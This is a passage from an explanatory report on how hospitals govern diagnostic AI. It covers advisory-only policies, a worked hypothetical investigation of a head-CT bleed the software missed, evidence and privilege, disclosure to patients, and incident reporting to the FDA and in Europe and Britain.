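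The researchers started with the records of a few patients who had healthy readings and survived. They then changed vital signs, such as breathing rate and blood pressure, to dangerous levels and checked whether the models predicted a high risk of death. Doctors reviewed 18 of the 177,507 artificial cases, and the researchers labelled the rest using published normal ranges. Results also varied widely between models. When several vital signs were abnormal, one recognised 6% of cases and another 69%.

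The 66% figure is not the rate at which diagnostic AI misses disease, but the study does show that a model can learn from thousands of ordinary records and still fail to react to a reading that would alarm any nurse. That is a good reason for a human check at the bedside, where the nurse can see the patient, but a weaker reason for having a radiologist check software that analyses the same image.

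### What a workable policy contains

A hospital does not have to write its policy from nothing. Kansas Health Institute's *AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), for example, combines core rules based on risk with optional modules for particular uses. But "a clinician decides" is too vague to tell staff what to do at two in the morning. For software that flags bleeds on head CTs, a workable policy could contain these clauses:

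| Clause | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Reorder the emergency worklist and mark suspected bleeds on adult head CTs, but never clear or report a scan |
| Who signs | The radiologist signs the report, and a named manager answers for the queue settings |
| When the result is shown | The worklist flag appears at once, and the mark on the image appears after the radiologist records a first reading |
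| What is recorded | The software version, its output, both readings, and the times when the scan arrived and the radiologist opened it |
| How an override is explained | The radiologist picks a reason from a short list and can add a comment |
| What patients are told | A notice explains the software's role, and staff tell patients if it contributed to harm |
| Who may switch it off | The senior radiologist on duty can stop it immediately, but only the AI committee can restart it |

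Mount Sinai Health System's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025), in force at the New York hospital group since February 2025, allows staff to use AI "only for specifically identified and approved uses". Approval for one use does not cover another, which stops staff from gradually extending a tool to new tasks. However, the policy defines an AI tool as software that "can independently change its own analytical methods". Read literally, this definition excludes image-reading software whose method stays fixed after sale, so other hospitals should not copy it.

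Clinicians can easily sign off on a report written with AI. Mount Sinai requires clinicians who use AI to write part of a patient's record to review it for accuracy and completeness, then sign it. Sign-off is harder when software reorders a worklist, because the order changes before anyone reviews the output. If Doncaster's staff applied their rule strictly, they could not use such software at all. A hospital that wants urgent scans read faster needs an explicit exception and a manager accountable for that exception.

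In the table, the mark on the image is delayed mainly so that the hospital has a record of what the radiologist thought before seeing it. Recording both readings automatically would also satisfy much of ECRI's recommendation that staff document when they used AI in a diagnosis and how it affected the process. Radiologists who had to write this out for every scan would soon resent the software or stop recording its use.

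Explanations for overrides should be short for the same reason. In the earlier example of 1,000 head CTs, the software wrongly flagged 59. If picking a reason from a list takes ten seconds, explaining all 59 overrides would take about ten minutes, while writing for two minutes about each would take nearly two hours. Requiring explanations only for overrides could also bias doctors towards agreeing with the software, because agreeing would be easier. The hospital could correct for this by also asking for reasons for a random sample of accepted flags.

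Sources differ on what hospitals should tell patients. Under the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance, hospitals should notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent "where and when relevant". The American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026) reports that ECRI goes further, recommending informed consent with a chance to opt out. Mount Sinai decides for each tool whether consent is needed, and where it isn't, a sign or website notice may be enough.

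An opt-out makes sense for a chatbot that takes a patient's history, but it could harm a patient waiting for a head CT. The man with the head injury could not be flagged and would wait behind every patient who was. For worklist software, a clear notice is better. Patients need some notice because, as the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) points out, clinical AI is often invisible to them and they cannot easily report problems with something they don't know about.

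At Mount Sinai, an AI committee may suspend a tool while investigating a report about it. That works for a suspected bias but is too slow for a fault that starts overnight. Someone on duty needs the authority to stop the software, and staff need to know how to manage the queue without it.

### Responsibility without time to check

Clinicians have good reason to suspect that an advisory-only policy protects the hospital by putting them at risk. They sign the report, while the hospital chooses the software and decides how many scans they must read. An MPS Foundation white paper on AI in health care describes frontline clinicians as wary of how AI will affect their decisions and their licences. Richard Anderson warns that a doctor who follows AI advice that departs from the standard of care has by definition violated that standard if the patient is harmed.

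A hospital can include time for checking AI drafts in the schedule. Suppose a radiologist takes ten minutes to read and report a head CT. An AI draft saves three minutes but takes two to check, so the net saving is one minute, and the radiologist can read between six and seven scans an hour. A manager who forgets the check would schedule eight or nine, and the radiologist could keep up only by skipping it. This is a realistic worry because radiologists' monthly workload nearly doubled after the software arrived in the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied.

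A policy can also divide responsibility according to control. The radiologist would answer for the reading, and the hospital for testing the software, setting up the queue and providing enough staff. This division does not bind a court, but it gives the radiologist something to cite when the schedule is impossible. The objection does hold for any policy that only requires a signature. If a hospital cannot give radiologists time to check the tool's output, it should stop using the tool for that work, because signing without checking may protect the hospital but does not protect patients or radiologists.

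### Withholding a better diagnosis

The other objection is that patients do worse when a doctor overrules software that is usually right. MAI-DxO solved more than twice as many of the hardest simulated cases as physicians did, so the harm could be large.

Under an advisory-only policy, the clinician still sees the AI's answer, so the policy harms the patient only if the clinician wrongly rejects that answer or takes too long to review it. A hospital can reduce wrong rejections while keeping the policy. Suppose radiologists reject 220 AI flags for bleeds in a year, and 20 of those flags were correct. If a second radiologist read every scan with a rejected flag, the extra work would be less than one scan a day, and some of the 20 bleeds would be found in time.

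This reply fails where no clinician is available. If a hospital's diabetes clinic has no eye specialist, requiring a specialist to review every retinal photograph may leave many patients without a result. The FDA has authorised autonomous software for that situation, and a blanket ban on such software would be hard to justify.

Hospital leaders on a panel in July 2026 supported human oversight but wanted to vary it by task. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) summarises this view as "Autonomy is a dial, not a switch." A board could keep AI advisory by default and list exceptions, each with a test on local patients and an expiry date. Mount Sinai already reviews tools used in patient care at least quarterly for their first two years, and such reviews would be a natural time to add or withdraw exceptions.

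## How does a hospital investigate an incident that involved AI?

Hospitals can investigate an incident that involved AI with the methods they already use for a wrong drug dose or a delayed operation. The investigators also need technical evidence to find out what the software received, what it produced and whether it makes the same mistake with other patients.

Suppose a 72-year-old woman who takes a blood thinner falls one Saturday night and has a head CT at 1:58 a.m. Software designed to detect bleeds does not flag the scan. A radiologist reports it as normal, and the emergency doctor sends her home. Fourteen hours later she returns, confused, and a second scan shows a large subdural bleed. A neuroradiologist reviews the first scan and sees a thin bleed there. The woman survives an operation but now has difficulty speaking.

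### Two methods that look beyond the individual

Many American hospitals would use root cause analysis, a structured inquiry into why an event happened. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015) describes a stricter version called root cause analysis and actions. The foundation's expert panel added "actions" to the name to emphasise that an analysis prevents no harm unless the hospital acts on it.

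Under RCA2, staff first care for the patient, make the area safe for others and set aside any equipment involved. Within 72 hours, one person scores the event for the severity of the harm and how likely it is to happen again. If the score calls for a review, a team of four to six people starts as soon as possible and aims to finish within 30 to 45 days. The team would interview the radiologist and the emergency doctor but not include them as members, because they might feel guilty or steer the review away from their own part in the event. The team draws a timeline, compares it with what should have happened and asks why each difference arose.

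RCA2 also ranks remedies by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Redesigning a connector so that staff cannot attach the wrong tube is a strong remedy. A software change or a lighter workload is intermediate, while training, warnings and new policies are weak. Each review should produce at least one strong or intermediate remedy and name one person responsible for carrying out each remedy.

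In England, NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (PSIRF) replaced a system that singled out "serious incidents" for investigation. NHS trusts now plan which kinds of incident to study and how. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) offers four methods, from a "swarm huddle", in which staff gather at the scene as soon as possible, to a full investigation. Trusts must fully investigate some events, including deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care. The woman survived, so her trust could probably choose which method to use. The guide directs effort towards incidents whose causes staff do not yet understand well, which is a good reason to investigate an early AI incident fully.

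The guide criticises root cause analysis, with some justification, for encouraging a simple chain of cause and effect. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes "root cause seduction", the habit of looking for a single cause, and reports that analyses commonly stop at human error. But the American panel also rejected the idea of a single root cause, so the two methods are fairly similar. Both look for several contributing factors, such as equipment, tasks and staffing, and both keep discipline out of the safety investigation.

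*After harm involving AI* (Johnston, Adams and Kalra, 2026) argues that hospitals do not need a separate procedure for AI and could instead adapt the London Protocol, a method of incident analysis from 2004. Vincent, Irving and colleagues describe a new edition of the protocol in *Systems analysis of clinical incidents*. *From Blame to Learning* reports that the new edition lists information systems and technology among eight levels of contributing factors. Under the 2026 proposal, investigators would reconstruct how the software, the clinicians and their surroundings worked together. They would not have to explain every calculation inside the model, just as they do not need complete access to a doctor's thoughts. They would need enough evidence to explain how the model's output affected the decision, which may require new duties to keep and share logs. The proposal appears in a short letter,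 and nobody has yet shown that it improves real investigations.

### What to save before it disappears

Evidence about software can vanish faster than evidence about a faulty pump. A developer can update a cloud-based product overnight, and a server may delete old logs automatically. On the day the hospital learns of the missed bleed, someone should save the following:

| Evidence | Where to look | What it helps to establish |
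|---|---|---|
| Software version, settings and routing rules | The hospital's AI inventory and the developer's release notes | Whether anything changed before the incident |
| The exact images the software received | The AI server | Whether the input was fit for the software |
| The output, any score and any error message | The AI server or the developer | Whether the software analysed the scan at all |
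| The display settings | The worklist and the image viewer | What the radiologist could see |
| Times of the scan, AI result, reading and report | The scanner, AI server, viewer and reporting system | Whether the result arrived before or during the reading |
| Staffing, workload and interruptions | The rota, reporting system and phone log | The conditions in which the radiologist worked |

The hospital should already have much of the information in the first row. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, guidance that the college approved in 2026, advises practices to record each model's version, deployment date, routing rules and local test results. It also advises manufacturers to notify customers before deploying a new version.

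The output needs particular care when a scan is unflagged, because the software may have analysed the scan and found nothing, or rejected it without analysing it. If the worklist shows a blank in both cases, a radiologist could mistake a rejected scan for one in which the software found nothing. A visible "not analysed" message would prevent this. The college encourages manufacturers to report whether the software processed or rejected each scan, and the reason for any rejection.

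The team also has to compare the clocks on different systems. In the woman's case, the viewer's log shows that the radiologist opened the scan at 2:11 and signed the report at 2:17. The AI server recorded its result at 2:09, but its clock is three minutes slow, so the "no bleed suspected" message actually appeared at 2:12, a minute after the radiologist opened the scan. Without this correction, the team could conclude that the radiologist had the result from the start. The team should ask the radiologist what they remember before showing them these times, which could change their recollection.

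Some of this evidence will often be missing. The EU's rule on keeping logs does not yet apply to AI in medical devices, so what is kept depends largely on the hospital's contract and its own settings. If the AI server has deleted the result, the team can look for a copy in the image archive, the worklist's message log or the developer's records. If there is no copy, the team should report that it does not know what the software produced, rather than infer it from how the product normally works. It should also report the missing log as a finding and recommend keeping logs for longer. A court may hold the missing evidence against a hospital that failed to preserve it.

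### Running the scan again

If the same version of the software still exists, the team can run the scan through it again in a test system, where the new result cannot overwrite the old one. The team should use the images that the software received that night, because the archive may contain other versions of the scan.

If the software misses the bleed again, the model probably cannot recognise it in those images. If the same version now flags the scan, something was different on the night, such as a changed setting or an incomplete transfer of the images. If only a newer version is available, a flag from it proves little about the version used that night. Investigators need to run a language model several times with exactly the same text and instructions, because it can give different answers to the same input.

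On the night of the incident, the woman's scan scored 0.31, below the 0.50 at which the software flags a bleed. The rerun gives the same score, so a temporary fault is unlikely. The team then checks whether the input was suitable. The hospital had sent the software 5 mm slices, which the developer's instructions allow, but in a thick slice, a thin bleed can blur into the bone beside it. The scanner had also produced 1 mm slices, and when the team runs those, the score rises to 0.62.

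The hospital would probably change the routing rule so that the software always receives the thin slices. RCA2 ranks this kind of remedy as intermediate, and it works without anyone having to remember it. If the woman had moved during the scan, the hospital might instead change when radiographers repeat a blurred scan. If the instructions excluded patients like her, the hospital would have to stop sending their scans to the software.

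The team will probably need the developer's help to get the score or an old version of the model. The developer may also know whether other hospitals have reported the same problem. But it has a commercial interest in blaming the images or the radiologist, so the hospital should keep its own copy of the evidence, put its questions in writing and run its own tests where it can. The hospital also has to protect the patient's data when it sends her scan outside.

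### One miss or a pattern?

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, distinguish a single error from a failure mode, which is a tendency to go wrong under certain conditions. They set out an audit with five stages:

1. **Scoping:** the auditors define what the tool is for and what benefit the hospital expects from it.
2. **Mapping:** they trace how the tool fits into patients' care and rank the ways it could fail.
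3. **Artifact collection:** they gather the relevant data, documents and earlier test results, and the model itself if they can get it.
4. **Testing:** they look for common features among the errors, measure performance in subgroups, and try difficult or altered inputs.
5. **Reflection:** they decide whether to keep using the tool and what to change.

The ranking in the second stage can combine how severe a failure would be, how often it might happen and how likely staff are to detect it. This ranking helps the auditors decide what to examine first but does not measure whether the tool is safe.

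Average performance can hide a serious weakness in a subgroup of patients. In an audit of software for detecting hip fractures, the error rate was 2.5% overall but 50% in patients with abnormal bones or joints. Another model, meant to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, had partly learned to recognise the drains doctors use to treat them. It performed much worse on patients without a drain, who are still waiting for treatment. Liu and colleagues therefore count a correct answer as an error if the model clearly reached it for the wrong reason.

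The hospital can do a small version of this audit for the woman's case. In the past year its doctors identified 200 bleeds on head CTs, and the software missed 14 of them, including hers. The developer gives a sensitivity of 94%, which would mean about 12 misses. Chance would produce 14 or more about three times in ten, so the total is consistent with the tool's known error rate. With 25 misses, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the hospital should suspend the tool until it knows the cause.

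The team then sorts the bleeds by type. The software missed ten of the 40 thin subdural bleeds (25%) and four of the other 160 (2.5%). The team should leave out the woman's scan because it prompted the search, but the software still missed nine of the remaining 39 thin subdural bleeds (23%). Liu and colleagues warn against treating such a result as definitive, because anyone who checks enough subgroups will find one with poor results by chance. The hospital could test the finding on scans from earlier years.

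Next, the team reruns the software on the scans of all ten thin bleeds it missed, this time with 1 mm slices, and it flags six of them. On 500 scans without a bleed, false alarms rise from 33 to 41. With the new routing rule, the software would have missed eight bleeds in the year instead of 14. If radiologists catch 85% of the bleeds that the software misses, the number missed by both would fall from 2.1 a year to 1.2.

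This leaves four thin bleeds that the software still cannot find. The hospital can warn radiologists about them, restrict the tool's use or withdraw it. The developer can retrain the model or lower the threshold for a flag, which would catch more bleeds but cause more false alarms. Liu and colleagues also describe a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance that the hospital sets in advance. If the tool falls below that level, staff stop using it immediately.

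Radiologists had caught 12 of the 14 misses, making those 12 near misses. The National Patient Safety Foundation cites estimates that near misses are 10 to 300 times as common as the harmful events they precede. The hospital might have found the weakness before the woman's fall if it had reviewed its near misses each month. The American College of Radiology recommends periodic reviews of complications and adverse events that may be related to AI, as part of existing peer-learning programmes, where radiologists discuss cases to learn from them. A hospital could add near misses to these reviews.

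### Did the missing flag change the reading?

The "no bleed suspected" message appeared while the radiologist was reading the scan, five minutes before they signed the report. They tell the team that they had already decided by then that the scan was normal. That may be true, but people are poor judges of what influenced them, and the hospital had no system for recording a radiologist's reading before the AI's result appeared.

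Hindsight also makes the neuroradiologist's opinion less useful than it seems. People tend to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened, which is called hindsight bias, and when they read a scan, knowing the outcome changes where they look. The neuroradiologist knew from the second scan where the bleed was and could go straight to it, while the first radiologist had to search the whole head.

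A fairer test is to mix the woman's first scan with 30 others and give them to radiologists who do not know about the case. Suppose ten radiologists read the scans without AI, and eight find the bleed. Another ten see the "no bleed suspected" message, and five find it. Two of the ten readers without the message missed the bleed, so it was harder to see than it looked in hindsight. The test is weaker evidence about the message's effect, because with so few readers the difference between the groups could easily be chance. Radiologists in a test also do not face the interruptions of a Saturday night and may search harder than usual.

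Few hospitals could spare 20 radiologists, but most could check their own records. If radiologists now spend less time on unflagged scans than they did before the hospital installed the software, they may be relying on it to flag anything abnormal. The hospital could address this by hiding the software's result until the radiologist has recorded a first reading. Evidence that this order improves accuracy is weak, but in the next investigation the hospital could at least see what the radiologist concluded before seeing the result.

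If radiologists miss thin bleeds just as often without the message, changing the display will not help much, and the team should look at reading conditions. NHS England's guide tells investigators to study "everyday work", meaning how staff actually do a task when conditions change. Suppose the radiologist had read nine scans and taken three phone calls in the previous hour. If that is normal for a Saturday night, the remedy is more staff or fewer interruptions.

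### Would a different workflow have caught the bleed?

In England, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) does not allow the safety investigation to decide whether the woman's harm was preventable. The team can still ask which change would most reduce the risk to future patients.

Two obvious changes would not have helped her. Moving flagged scans up the worklist would not have moved hers, because the software did not flag it, and the radiologist opened it within 13 minutes anyway. Running the same software as a second check after the reading would have produced the same miss.

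A second radiologist might have caught the patient's bleed. In the comparison of three AI products on emergency scans, a second radiologist found two-thirds of the bleeds that the software had flagged and the first radiologist had missed, though this patient's may have been harder to see. If a second radiologist had read her scan at 8 a.m., the hospital could have called her back about eight hours before she returned on her own.

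Workload affects which patients should get that second reading. If the hospital has 3,500 unflagged head CTs a year and each takes five minutes to read again, rereading them all would take 292 hours. Rereading only those of the 700 patients on blood thinners would take 58 hours. This is the more sensible choice, because a missed bleed would also harm those patients most.

The second radiologist should not see the first report or the AI's result. RCA2 makes a similar distinction for drug doses, ranking independent calculations by two nurses as an intermediate safeguard but one person's review of another's calculation as a weak one. A clinician's approval of an AI's answer after seeing it is closer to the weak safeguard, which is a good argument against relying on it as a hospital's main protection.

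### Why "the radiologist should have checked" is inadequate

The radiologist did check the scan, reading it for six minutes, but missed a bleed that some of their colleagues would also have missed. The finding that they should have checked could be made about almost every missed diagnosis, and it doesn't explain why any of them happened.

Treating human error as the root cause also leads to weak remedies. The hospital might send the radiologist on a course or remind everyone to be careful, but the software would still miss about 14 bleeds a year. If radiologists caught 85% of those, they would still miss about two, whoever was on duty. The National Patient Safety Foundation rejects human error as a root cause because if a well-trained person makes a mistake in normal working conditions, others are likely to make it too.

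The finding can also hide how much harder it is to disagree with the software than to agree with it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a thyroid nodule that a doctor judges to be a harmless cyst but an AI tool marks as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary care. Rejecting it means documenting the decision and reassuring the patient, and exposes the patient to harm if the AI was right. An investigator who asks only whether the doctor checked the output will miss this added work and risk.

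RCA2 excludes criminal acts, patient abuse, substance abuse by staff and deliberately unsafe acts from the safety review. If the viewer's log showed that the radiologist had signed the report without opening the images, the team should refer the matter to managers. Under PSIRF, an employer, professional regulator, coroner or the police may need to look at a case, but they do so separately from the safety investigation.

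If a radiologist signed off a scan without opening it, the hospital should find out whether colleagues do the same. It may be misconduct if only one radiologist does it. But if half the department does it by the end of a night shift, managers have probably given them more work than they can do, and removing one radiologist wouldn't fix that.

### Which records stay out of court?

Privilege is legal protection that keeps certain records out of court. It is meant to let hospital staff speak openly about mistakes without a patient's lawyer obtaining a record of what they said. American hospitals rely on two main kinds.

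State peer-review laws generally protect the discussions and conclusions of committees that review the quality of care, but the protection varies widely. Federal courts often refuse to apply it to claims under federal law, and Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents.

The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects "patient safety work product". This is mainly information and analysis that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization, a federally listed body that collects and studies incidents. The protection applies in state and federal courts, with some exceptions. It does not cover the patient's medical record or other original records, even if the hospital sends copies to the patient safety organization.

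In the woman's case, the CT images and radiology reports are original records that her lawyer could obtain, and the viewer's log and the AI's original output very probably are too. The team's interview notes and its discussion of causes may be privileged if the hospital set up the review correctly. The rerun may be privileged if the team ran it for the patient safety organization, but probably not if the hospital ran it as routine maintenance or to meet a legal reporting duty. Courts have disagreed about records that serve both purposes, so the hospital should take legal advice before it starts testing.

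Privilege does not excuse the radiologist from testifying about what they saw or the hospital from making mandatory reports to outside bodies. If the AI is a regulated device, the federal Act also allows the hospital to share protected material about it with the FDA and with the developer, as the device's manufacturer.

The United Kingdom has no comparable privilege for a hospital's own safety investigation. In England, a hospital can withhold a document if its main purpose was to prepare for litigation, but a PSIRF report would rarely qualify because its purpose is learning. The Health and Care Act 2022 generally prohibits the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems across the NHS in England, from disclosing what witnesses say, though the High Court can order disclosure. This protection does not cover what a radiologist tells their own trust's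 investigators.

The American approach should make it easier for staff to speak openly, while the British one gives patients a better chance of seeing the hospital's analysis. The difference is smaller than it looks for AI incidents, because much of the best evidence is original logs and images.

### What must the hospital tell the patient?

The hospital should speak to the woman and her family before the investigation finishes. The National Patient Safety Foundation treats telling the patient about the event as a separate process that runs alongside the review.

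In England, a statutory duty of candour applies when an unexpected incident causes death or sufficiently serious harm. Brain surgery and lasting difficulty with speech would almost certainly qualify if they appear to result from the missed bleed. The trust must tell the woman or her representative in person as soon as reasonably practicable, give a true account of the facts it knows, explain what further enquiries it will make, apologise and follow up in writing. An apology is not in itself an admission of liability. The duty does not mention AI, but the software's miss is one of the known facts, so the trust should include it in its account.

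The United States has no general federal equivalent. In 2001, the Joint Commission began requiring accredited hospitals to tell patients about unanticipated outcomes, and some states have their own disclosure laws. Pennsylvania, for example, requires written disclosure within seven days of a serious event or its discovery. Most states keep some expressions of sympathy out of court, but fewer protect admissions of fault, so hospitals can be cautious about what they say.

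In the first conversation, the hospital could explain that a thin bleed was visible on the first scan, that neither the software nor the radiologist identified it, and that the hospital does not yet know why. It should avoid saying that "the AI failed", because the thick slices may have contributed to the miss. The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends that patients and families later hear the findings and have a chance to comment on the proposed changes. An American hospital can usually explain the facts and the changes without handing over its privileged analysis.

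The search for similar cases may also reveal patients who need to know about their own scans. Radiologists caught 12 of the 14 bleeds that the software missed. The other two patients were the woman and a man who came back with a headache three days after his scan. Nobody filed an incident report about him, and he may not know that his first scan showed a bleed, so the hospital should tell him too.

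## What do incident reports show, and what do they miss?

Besides telling the patient, a hospital may have to report a harmful case to the software's maker, a regulator or a national safety service. Reports from many hospitals could reveal a weakness in the software that no single hospital sees often enough to notice. These reports are especially useful because there is little other evidence about how AI devices affect patients' health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found that, of the AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025, researchers had evaluated only those three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

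### Who must report, and to whom?

If an American hospital had treated the 72-year-old woman whose subdural bleed the software missed, her harm would count as a serious injury under the FDA's device-reporting rules (21 CFR Part 803), because she needed brain surgery and still has difficulty speaking. If the facts reasonably suggested that the software may have contributed, the hospital would have to tell the manufacturer, and the manufacturer would have to tell the FDA. Neither would need to prove that the software caused the harm, and the rules cover user error as well as product faults.

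| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital | A death | The FDA and the maker | 10 working days |
| US hospital | A serious injury | The maker, or the FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |
| Maker selling in the US | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | The FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if it must act to prevent substantial harm to the public |
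| Maker selling in the EU | A serious incident | The national device authority | 15 days, 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration, 2 for a serious public health threat |
| Maker selling in Great Britain | A serious incident | The MHRA | The same as in the EU |

The hospital would not have to report the 12 bleeds that the software missed and radiologists caught, because those misses caused no death or serious injury. The maker might have to report them as malfunctions, but it is unclear whether a single miss counts as a malfunction, since the maker's own figures allow for some misses. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the example of a tool that estimates a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the tool has not necessarily malfunctioned. If it estimates 80% for each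 of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but no report about one patient would reveal it.

EU device law partly addresses this problem by also requiring manufacturers to report a significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could change the balance of benefit and risk. The law does not require hospitals to report incidents, though some member states do.

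The EU AI Act's *Article 73* adds a separate reporting duty for makers of high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes early warning of harmful patterns as one purpose of this duty. For medical devices, however, the article covers only breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. Software that missed more bleeds in one ethnic group might qualify if it breached discrimination law, but the woman's injury would be reported under device law alone.

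Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not postpone it, though it should not affect diagnostic devices until August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to cover them. Device makers had lobbied for their products to be regulated only under device law, but the final text kept them under both device law and the AI Act, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73 when the Omnibus became law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

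In the United Kingdom, clinicians and patients can report suspected problems with devices, including software, through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. NHS staff in England also record incidents and near misses in the Learn from Patient Safety Events service, which NHS England uses to look for risks across hospitals. A trust investigating the woman's case would use both, because Yellow Card reports go to the MHRA, which can act against a product, and the NHS service covers all kinds of care.

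Device-reporting duties do not cover software outside device law. A text-based tool that meets the FDA's four criteria is not a device, so nobody has to tell the agency when its advice contributes to an injury. The same is true of a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor uses to summarise a patient's record. Hospitals can still report such cases voluntarily, and their own safety rules may require an internal report.

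### What the FDA's database contains

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). To find reports about machine-learning devices, researchers searched it for each product on a list of 508, by name or approval number, and confirmed that the devices they found used machine learning. This left 266 reports about 25 devices, covering January 2015 to October 2021.

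Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, and hospitals or other care facilities filed only 11. Sixteen per cent of all the reports described actual harm. The main contributor was a problem with the data entering the device in 82% of cases and an algorithm error in 25 reports (9%). Only 18 reports involved a mistake in how someone used the device, but ten of those described harm, compared with 33 of the other 248.

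These reports are not evidence that diagnostic algorithms rarely fail. One mammography device accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, and many of the harms involved scans that stopped partway, so patients needed more X-rays. Only one report concerned computer-assisted detection software. The finding about use is more relevant to advisory tools, though 18 reports are too few for a precise estimate.

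Some incident reports are too vague to show whether AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), in npj Digital Medicine, covers 429 reports about devices that contain AI. It classes 108 of them (25.2%) as potentially related to the AI and another 148 (34.5%) as too vague to tell. If all 108 did involve the AI, the share of reports that involved it could be anywhere from 25% to 60%.

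Later work found more reports but little more information. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, and most concerned a laboratory system that identifies microbes or a home blood glucose meter. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% of reports for devices in general.

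The categories can also mislead. Both deaths in that dataset involved users of the glucose meter, but neither report linked the death to the device. In another case, a heart analysis gave a false negative result, and the patient needed urgent treatment. The maker reported an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues caution that the makers with the most reports may simply be the most diligent.

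Most AI devices have no incident reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study, found 489 reports about 36 devices (5.2% of those it examined). The devices without reports may be safe, little used or poorly monitored. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* explains that researchers cannot easily search for AI failures because the standard codes group AI with ordinary programs under software problems.

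Reporting is also weak for medical devices in general. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes research showing that the FDA let some companies file incomplete, inaccurate and late information. The researchers estimated that this led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events.

### Can a report prove that AI caused harm?

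The TruDi Navigation System illustrates how hard it is to prove AI's part in an injury, although it is not a diagnostic tool. It shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) compares reports from before and after the device gained AI features in 2021. In the device's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the 2021 change, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and those dated up to November 2025 describe injuries to at least ten people.

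Reports rose from about three a year to about 25, which is a good reason to investigate. But if surgeons had also begun using the system nine times as often, the rate per operation would be roughly unchanged. Other parts of the product may have changed too, and doctors may have become more alert to problems. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link and that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. The FDA warns that these reports cannot establish blame on their own.

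To identify the AI's role in an incident, an investigator would need to know which AI functions were running, what the screen showed, where the instruments actually were, and whether the older software would have shown something else. A hospital may find some of this evidence in its own inquiry, but a short report to the FDA rarely contains it.

A device's manufacturer often holds the best evidence about an incident and has a stake in what the review concludes. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to detect abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, and that some of the other incidents came from how data appeared on screen. It declined to explain every case in full, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

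The news agency found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 across all the products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115, or about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. This share doesn't measure how often AI was at fault, because a software problem may have nothing to do with AI, and a report that doesn't mention software may describe an AI error that nobody recognised.

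### A search that found no mention of AI

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital system for veterans, gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots that they may use with patient information. Staff use them for tasks such as drafting clinical notes and summarising care. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026) warned of a potential risk to patients. According to MeriTalk, the inspectors found no "formal mechanism to identify, track, or resolve risks" from generative AI. Task & Purpose pointed out that the two-page memorandum described no specific case in which the tools had put a patient at risk.

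The VA Office of Inspector General published its full findings in June, in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Inspectors searched the system in which staff record errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI.

The absence of reports is weak evidence that the chatbots caused no problems. The reporting system had no category for AI, and staff could not tag notes that a chatbot had helped to write. Someone reporting a delayed diagnosis would probably file it as a delay, without knowing that a chatbot had left a symptom out of the notes. The VA also could not measure how often clinicians used the tools. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared with colleagues, 79 were for clinical work, so clinical use was evidently not rare.

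The inspectors also cited an outside study of AI-written clinical notes, in which 1.5% of sentences contained invented content. The researchers judged 44% of these inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. At those rates, 1,000 unedited sentences would contain about seven serious inventions. The VA's chatbots may have a higher or lower error rate, but they are unlikely to have made no errors.

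The VA plans to add an AI category to its reporting system, train staff to recognise AI-related incidents and consider AI's role during root cause analysis. It aims to finish integrating AI risks into its safety programmes by April 2027. Labelling AI-written text in the medical record would probably help more than a new category, because staff can select "AI" only if they know AI was involved.

### Why a count is not an error rate

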